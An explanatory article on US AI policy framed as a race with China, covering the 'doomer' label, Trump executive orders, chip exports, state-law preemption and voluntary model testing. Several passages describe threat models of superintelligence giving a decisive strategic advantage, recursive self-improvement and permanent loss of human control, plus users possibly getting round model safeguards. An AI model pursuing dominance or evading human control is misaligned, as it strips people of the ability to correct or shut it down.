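# The AI race with China in US policy, and the claim that warnings of AI doom have been disproven

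## What do US officials mean by an AI race with China, and who are the "doomers"?

Since about 2017, American politicians, defence officials and technology executives have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. Over time, this description has become a way of judging policy, in which anything that slows American AI companies, such as a safety law or a pause in development, counts as helping China. Officials in the second Trump administration also argue that the people who warn of catastrophe from AI, whom they call "doomers", have turned out to be wrong.

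On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He did not explain what it would take to win AI. Thirteen months earlier David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI, had announced on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarised the next day. The term "doomer" covers people who disagree with one another about a great deal.

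Four officials come up repeatedly in the dispute. Sacks, a venture capitalist, has done the most to tie the two arguments together, and news reports give him several different titles. Through 2025 and into 2026 he was the White House's AI and crypto "czar", as a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of service. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that his term had ended and that he would now co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. An Associated Press caption from January, in Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026), already calls him chairman of that council, while Fortune (2026) was still calling him czar in the same week, so the two roles seem to have overlapped. By June, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) was describing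 him as a former czar. The phrase "top Trump adviser on AI", in the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that September, refers to his influence rather than an office.

Michael Kratsios, the council's other co-chair, is Trump's science and technology adviser and a former managing director of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers and the Pentagon. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and served as senior policy adviser on AI. In early June 2026 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance, also a former venture capitalist, has championed working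 with AI companies rather than regulating them.

### Three races under one name

An arms race, in the strict sense, is a military build-up in which each rival responds to the other. Winning one in AI would mean fielding better systems than China's for weapons, intelligence and cyber operations. Such a victory is never final, because the loser can keep building. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, described the race in these military terms when he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the winner would be the country "able to most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, quotes him in its investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

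Sacks usually means a more commercial contest. He defines winning as "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", where the stack includes everything from chips and data centres to models and the applications that run on them. He measures success by market share and the power over technical standards that comes with it. A country can do well in this contest without reaching a finish line, and two countries can both do well. Exports count as progress, in some cases even exports to the rival. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own, though anyone who sees the contest as an arms race would regard the same sale as arming the enemy.

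The most dramatic version is a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all mental work, or to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief behind this race the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems first take over most AI research and build better AI, which does the research better still, a process called recursive self-improvement. Human expertise stops limiting progress, and a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its systems to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and coordinated swarms of drones. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning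 a lead large enough to dominate every rival, and it could shut down all other AI programmes by threat or by force.

How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. Two developers on the same growth curve stay the same number of months apart however steep the curve becomes, but the gap in capability between them grows with the steepness. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the same lead is a factor of 64. The doctrine's supporters therefore care so much about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a fast takeoff, lasting days to months, a modest lead might decide the race, at least if the leader used it to stop the follower. In a slow one, lasting years or more, the follower has time to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay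 "Situational Awareness" (2024) is the best-known statement of the case, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Of the three races, this is the only one that has a finish line and in which coming second might mean losing everything.

American officials move between the three, sometimes within a sentence. Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reports a July 2026 television interview in which Trump compared AI to the internet, an economic comparison, and then added that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", which makes it sound as if there were one prize. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that losing America's edge "in the global competition" would be "a national security threat". In a June 2026 order on cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register (2026), Trump promised to strengthen "both our national security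 and our global AI dominance". Sacks, who defines victory by the spread of American technology, warned that same month that too much regulation could make the country lose a lead of six to nine months. Months are a more natural unit for comparing the strongest models than for measuring market share.

Switching between these meanings matters because evidence about one race may be of little use in judging another. A Chinese company could be half a year behind on the best models and still win customers across much of the world with cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Whether China is winning then depends on which race officials mean, and they seldom specify.

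### "Super Intelligence" and superintelligence

This has recently become harder to follow because the government changed its term for AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier and then polled his social media followers, about 65% of whom preferred it to "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

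In the order, Trump defined SI as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't depend on how capable a system is. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the statute, which covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. That would include a program that recommends films. Trump also gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Arguments about extinction use the older sense of superintelligence, normally written as one word without capitals, which still means a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability.

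Two White House pages mainly describe a contest for markets, although their wording suggests a race to superintelligence. *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* opens with "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence." That is the first line of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan with the noun changed, and the page's next sentence is about who will have "the largest SI ecosystem" and so set global standards. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, on a newer government website, also starts with "a race for Super Intelligence" and then discusses standards and "economic and security rewards".

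Use of the new name has been inconsistent. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Giella found both terms side by side on State Department and Energy Department pages, and California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep the old one. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded that it "attaches importance" to the change.

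### How the framing took hold

In 2017 China's State Council published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan immediately drew attention in American defence circles. The contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the coming AI contest with China to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2019 Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI.

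The National Security Commission on AI set out a detailed programme based on this framing in 2021. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its members said that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They recommended more federal money for research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter export controls to limit foreign sales of chipmaking equipment.

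The Biden administration acted on that last idea in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The controls aimed to limit China's compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI, and above all to build frontier models, the most capable at any given time. According to Transformer, the people behind the controls included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future) at Oxford. Several had spent time at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks now names Moskovitz among the financiers of the doomers. The race policy that hurt China most therefore came partly from the circles Sacks accuses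 of wanting to lose the race.

ChatGPT appeared a month after the controls, and the idea spread quickly through the administration that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever reached it first a lasting advantage. Restricting chips became the way for the United States to keep China from reaching it. Axios reporters who interviewed Biden's senior staff in January 2025 found that every background conversation "came back to China". Outside government, Aschenbrenner was writing that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that a coalition of democracies scale up fast, deny key chips to rivals, and then offer authoritarian states a share of AI's benefits in return for reform.

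In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that reports to Congress each year, made the goal explicit when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The comparison to the crash effort that built the first atomic bomb fits only the third kind of race, which a single country wins.

On 20 January 2025 Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to the best American systems of the time. Sacks took this as vindication, saying that R1 showed the race was close and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Under Biden the race had been a reason to restrict exports, and now it became a reason to deregulate at home as well. The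 new advisers also had a different idea of what winning meant. Krishnan, quoted in Transformer, dismissed the notion that AGI was near as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Someone who believes that has much less reason to keep chips from China to reach AGI first, and more reason to sell American technology everywhere.

### Whom the framing serves

Transformer's investigation draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and two others. They accuse technology companies of promoting the race because it was profitable. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". When senators questioned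 Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Wang, whose company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

The race framing has been most useful against regulation. In 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group with funding from Meta, used the same warning against a "patchwork" of state laws. The patchwork objection is the standard argument for preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state law. OpenAI's submission to the White House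 on the 2025 action plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

This is good evidence that companies invoke China when they want something, but weaker evidence that they invented the fear. The Chinese plan was real, and officials had strategic reasons to take it seriously whatever lobbyists told them. The chip controls are the hardest policy to explain by lobbying alone, because they reduced American chipmakers' sales. Nvidia, the largest of those chipmakers, called such controls "misguided". Companies also disagree about how to respond to the race, with Anthropic asking for tighter controls and Nvidia for looser ones. Transformer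 itself acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

However, the claim that the security concern came first is harder to establish than its defenders suppose. Altman was making his pitch in the same year that China published its plan, and industry figures held many of the seats on Schmidt's commission, so public alarm and private interest developed together from the start. Transformer isn't a disinterested observer either, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is on one side of the dispute. The article discloses this and includes the foundation among those who shaped Biden's race policy.

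Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", but in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI could at some point let a leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely. He worries that the story of such a race could start one by persuading each side that the other is already racing.

Sacks and his allies make a similar accusation against those who warn about AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI to achieve regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to suit established companies. The suspicion has some basis, since large developers can afford compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. But motive cannot settle either dispute, because a warning about China or AI may be right even if a company profits from it.

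### Who gets called a doomer

The word "doomer" mainly refers to people who think advanced AI may cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "extinction doctrine". (One of them, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.) The extinction doctrine is most similar to the dominance doctrine, whose supporters want to win the race to superintelligence. Both groups think superintelligence is possible, perhaps soon, and would overwhelm any opponent. They disagree about whether it can be controlled. Supporters of the dominance doctrine assume that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it, while those who fear extinction think nobody is on course to learn how in time.

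Krishnan's scepticism about AGI fits neither camp. It is closer to what the same authors call the "replacement doctrine", a broad family of views that AI will do much of the work people do now, with large benefits and real harms, but will not give one country control of the world or end human civilisation. Someone with that view has reason to dismiss the doomers, but less reason to talk as though whoever comes first wins everything.

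People who take the risk of extinction seriously give widely different odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title more or less literally for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Someone who gives 5% odds thinks such an outcome will very probably be avoided, but may still want strict rules, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

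Officials and journalists stretch the word further. Fortune describes the doomer mindset as the view that "unconstrained AI will eventually amount to a net negative for humanity", which would include many people who worry mainly about jobs or disinformation. In November 2025 Sacks attributed public distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion network of donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Fortune (2025) reported that he named Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This use of the label classifies people more by who funds them than by what they predict.

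Many of the people called "doomers" reject the label. It suggests that they are certain of disaster and resigned to it, but most of them speak of a probability and are asking for action. Several of them also build the technology, and Amodei is the clearest example. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, which supporters now call pacing and distinguish from a general halt. He has also argued for years that China must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, and his signature is among those of the technology leaders on the "Super Intelligence" document that Trump posted online. In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer. He explained that his father had died of an illness for which a far better treatment arrived a few years later, and that he knew the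 harm slow progress could do.

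## What has the race argument changed in US policy?

Trump has cited China to defend most of his second-term AI measures, but usually in speeches and at signing ceremonies. His executive orders of January 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 did much to set federal AI policy, but none of them names China. They refer to "global AI dominance" and unnamed adversaries. This makes it harder to tell what the race argument has changed, because a president can cite a rival to justify something he already wanted to do.

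### Replacing Biden's order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. In January 2025, three days after revoking that order, Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed American dominance in AI. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

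Nothing in the replacement depended on China's actions. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order, which the party accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Nobody in Washington has restored the reporting duty since. Garekar (2026) noted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the United States still had no AI-specific safety laws in September 2026.

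### The Action Plan of July 2025

The advisers delivered "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", with more than 90 recommended policies, on 23 July 2025. In its opening, quoted by Asia Times, they compared the contest with China to the space race. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is more varied than its title suggests.

Officials wrote that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". They proposed asking businesses which federal rules hindered AI, and reviewing investigations opened under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. They also wanted agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. But they said Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws", which is hard to reconcile with the later campaign against state laws.

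The officials mentioned China by name in only a few places. They wanted to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies. They based their case for open-weight models on the commercial race, writing that such models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value".

The plan also included a good deal of safety work. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposed a military research programme on that problem and on controlling AI systems. It asked the Commerce Department's testing centre to check frontier models for risks in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also sought to require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.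 The plan gave America's lead in the race as a reason to test models more, because the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have.

Other recommendations have no visible connection with China, such as deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk. The plan does not cover copyright, but Trump linked the issue to China when he presented the plan. Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues report in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that he said developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from, and that "China's not doing it".

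The action plan has no legal force of its own, but Trump signed three executive orders to accompany it, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One barred "woke AI" from the federal government, another sped up permits for data centres, and the third promoted exports of the American technology stack.

### Data centres and electricity

The comparison with China is most concrete on electricity. In the plan, officials complained that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s "while China has rapidly built out their grid". They recommended exempting data centres from full environmental review where construction normally has no significant effect on the environment, opening federal land to them, and preventing power plants from closing too early. They also wanted to keep adversaries' technology out of the data centres.

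Biden also wanted more data centres. A week before he left office, he signed an order on AI infrastructure. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* says the order dealt with what the country needed for "economic competitiveness in artificial intelligence". Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025, in the order that set out his own permitting rules. Both presidents wanted data centres built faster, but they disagreed about conditions, since Biden had tied the use of federal sites to clean power.

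Local opposition has become the main political obstacle to building data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complain of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a weekly briefing from early June, describes earlier signs of this opposition. New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on data centres, the governor of Illinois had suspended their tax breaks, and only 26% of Americans supported building them, the lowest share among 15 large economies. Labour unions, which want the construction jobs, had helped defeat restrictions in four states.

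Some members of Congress have also linked opponents of data centres to the race with China. Transformer reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee suspected China of fuelling the opposition and asked the White House to look into it. Even if China has encouraged some of the campaigns, households that object to their electricity bills have their own reason to oppose data centres.

### The attempts to override state laws

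In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how its proponents warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it. By then his compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, had collapsed. Blackburn feared the moratorium would block state laws that protected children online and gave musicians control over imitations of their voices, and the warning about China did not persuade her to give them up.

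*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but did not have the votes. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that to win the race, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and that 50 different sets of state rules made this impossible.

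When Trump signed the executive order to curb state AI rules, he said "There's only going to be one winner here," and that he expected it to be the United States or China (IANS, *Trump signs AI order to curb state rules*). He also pointed out that Chinese companies have a single place to go for government approval, according to the Associated Press report in ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). This comparison is a good argument for one national rulebook, particularly for start-ups that cannot afford lawyers in every state, but not for making that rulebook lenient. China requires companies to register public chatbots with the government, whereas Trump asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

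A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump had to work indirectly. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the most onerous ones. States with laws on that list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways to override state rules with existing or new federal ones. He asked his advisers to draft legislation that would exempt state laws on child safety, the state's own use of AI, and, with some exceptions, data centres.

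The order's main example of a bad law is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which covers AI used in decisions such as hiring. Trump objected that the ban might force models to produce false results to treat groups equally. That objection is ideological and doesn't depend on competition with China. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against the Colorado law.

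The most serious attempt at a federal replacement also came that month. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The override covers state laws on how companies develop models, but not those on how people deploy them. In exchange, large developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether they were doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, although an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

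Few people with influence over the bill liked it. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, some senior Republicans thought the preemption too narrow, and several AI safety groups opposed overriding the states at all. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was still hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation. State laws therefore remained in force in December 2026, with no general federal standard.

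### Voluntary testing

The race argument most directly affected a measure that Trump eventually signed. In May 2026 his staff prepared an order that would have let developers voluntarily submit advanced models for a 90-day government review. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* cites a Politico report that Trump withdrew it. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes his explanation on 21 May that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

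Twelve days later he signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government ones, uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Trump included a statement that nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The rest mainly concerns cyber defence, including a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to coordinate the search for software flaws.

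The order divided the administration. Transformer reported that Sacks led the attempts to stop it, but that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, revived it after Trump pulled it, together with Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, who directs national cyber policy. Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan at the White House, called the signing a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" and a mistake. He expected the classified tests to become the basis of a licensing system, despite what Trump had written about licences. The policy analyst Dave Kasten considered 30 days a reasonable compromise but was concerned that a review before release does not cover use inside the company. Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

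OpenAI agreed to take part. The race argument thus delayed federal testing by less than two weeks and probably shortened it, but did not prevent it.

### Chips: one argument for two opposite policies

Officials have had to choose between different versions of the race argument when deciding which chips to let China buy. Nvidia responded to the Biden administration's export controls by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration changed course and promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

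Trump went further that December, announcing that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for giving the government a 25% share. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20.

The argument for restricting chip sales to China starts from the scarcity of compute. Companies in the United States and allied countries dominate the production of advanced chips, and China cannot yet make enough good ones. Each chip a Chinese developer buys therefore adds to what China can train and run. The Action Plan described compute as essential to "novel military capabilities" and called denying it to adversaries a matter of national security. It recommended using location features in chips to check that buyers had not moved them to forbidden countries, and extending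 export controls to the components of chipmaking machines.

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will turn to Huawei, which will use the revenue to improve its own chips and eventually compete with Nvidia everywhere. If Chinese programmers keep working with Nvidia's chips and software, they say, the United States keeps some influence over them and the sales pay for American research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made a similar case for years.

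Official policy has borrowed from both. The export section of the Action Plan aims to supply "allies and partners" so that they do not turn to rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Trump announces AI Action Plan for the United States* notes that this is close to Huang's position, and that the same document calls for more export controls. About a week before publishing the plan, the administration had agreed to let the H20 back into China. In practice, it was applying to China the idea of dependence that the plan applied to allies.

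The two sides disagree about whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Chinese factories could already meet demand, American sales would mostly take business from Huawei. As long as they cannot, Chinese companies can buy everything Huawei makes and American chips as well. The Chinese government has also resisted the dependence that Lutnick described. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20, and it has strong reasons to support domestic chipmakers however many foreign chips are available. This weakens the case for selling, though supporters of sales can reply that a ban removes any remaining temptation to buy American chips and gives Chinese companies no choice but to invest in Huawei.

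The rules of January 2026 were a compromise. The Commerce Department stopped refusing licences by default for sales of H200-class chips to China and began to consider applications case by case. Sellers had to show that American customers would not go short, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and total shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller supplied to American buyers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The cap limits how much China gains from the chips, but also how dependent on them it can become.

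Around the start of June 2026, the Commerce Department added guidance that exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to third countries if the company receiving them is headquartered in China. According to Transformer, at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were then trying to get access to H200s through brokers and by renting computing time. Two were already on the department's blacklist. So approving only certain customers may not determine who ends up using the chips.

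### When security came before speed

In the same month that Trump ruled out mandatory licences for AI models, his administration banned two of the most advanced ones, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards on the models' cyber abilities. The administration used export-control law, Garekar explains, because there was no AI safety law to use. Congress wrote that law to control what leaves the country, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell at home.

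The ban is hard to reconcile with the view that any delay to an American company helps China. Anthropic is one of the leading American developers, and the government stopped it from selling its best products. Someone who sees the race as a military one could defend the decision, since hackers working for a foreign government could use the models too. But officials who accept that reasoning can no longer object to a safety rule merely because it slows a company down. They have to weigh the harm from the delay against the danger.

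A second case came in early December 2026, when The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and payments secret, and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

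Keeping such findings quiet would protect Americans from attacks, but it could also preserve an advantage over other countries, which an agency that breaks codes has obvious reasons to want. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research. She reasoned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Officials normally say something similar about China, but Goldwasser's argument opposed what their own intelligence agency had asked for.

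### Opposition in the states, in Congress and at the polls

States have continued to legislate despite the December order. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious incidents. Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 with a bill under which outside auditors would check whether companies follow their plans. Most of these companies do business in all three states, so such rules can shape their behaviour nationally even if Congress does nothing.

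Much of the resistance comes from Trump's own party. Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, said in June that he disagreed with Trump about overriding state laws. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and accused it of acting recklessly and causing harm in an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race".

Donors have put large sums into this dispute. Leading the Future, the fund of Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who favour safety rules. Public First also supports export controls on chips, so donors on both sides are paying to promote some version of competition with China. The networks do not always oppose each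 other. In June, Transformer found that both planned to spend money on the same Republican, Kevin Hern of Oklahoma. Leading the Future's sister organisation admitted that a contractor had run fake social media accounts for it, including one posing as a violent anti-AI activist, and OpenAI distanced itself from the group.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of how voters view the AI race with China. A federal AI standard and tougher oversight become more likely when the new Congress begins in January 2027, though Trump can still veto any bill.

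Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed the most restrictive one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. According to Reason, Casar said in November that his priority for the new Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

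Opinion polls suggest that most voters do not accept the trade officials have offered them, which is faster AI development in exchange for fewer safety rules. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result. However, the options did not mention China, and some respondents might have answered differently if slower development had meant a Chinese lead. In the same survey about four in five said it was important for the United States to have more advanced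 AI than other countries, so many people evidently want both safety rules and an American lead.

### What the race explains

The Action Plan's explanation for all this is that American leadership depends on companies building and selling AI quickly, and that government should remove obstacles. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the deregulatory part of this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that moving faster always does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risks. He argues that this belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and the lead brings more security than the rules would have. He rejects all three assumptions and concludes that the idea survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

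His account of motives fits some measures well. Companies had pressed for preemption with warnings about China, but it would save them compliance costs even if there were no foreign competitor. Industry leaders also praised the Action Plan for its benefits to them. In statements collected by The American Presidency Project, the chip designer Arm welcomed faster construction of data centres and more exports, and Aaron Levie of the software company Box welcomed the removal of "roadblocks". Praise after the fact does not prove that companies wrote the policy. But along with the 2024 platform and the complaints about bias in the December order, it suggests that Trump would have repealed Biden's order and attacked state laws even without a race with China.

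Abiri is less persuasive on how rules affect innovation. As he acknowledges in a footnote, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, where companies had years to adapt. A few months' delay might matter more in AI. His description of a government that gives up safety for speed also doesn't fit everything the administration did in 2026, which included setting up model testing and banning two leading products.

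The race does explain the restrictions on chips, which Nvidia fought and which cost it billions of dollars in sales. It also explains part of the push for electricity. China's faster construction is a real advantage there, and Biden reached a similar conclusion. Concern about cyberattacks explains the June order and the ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 better than the race or deregulation.

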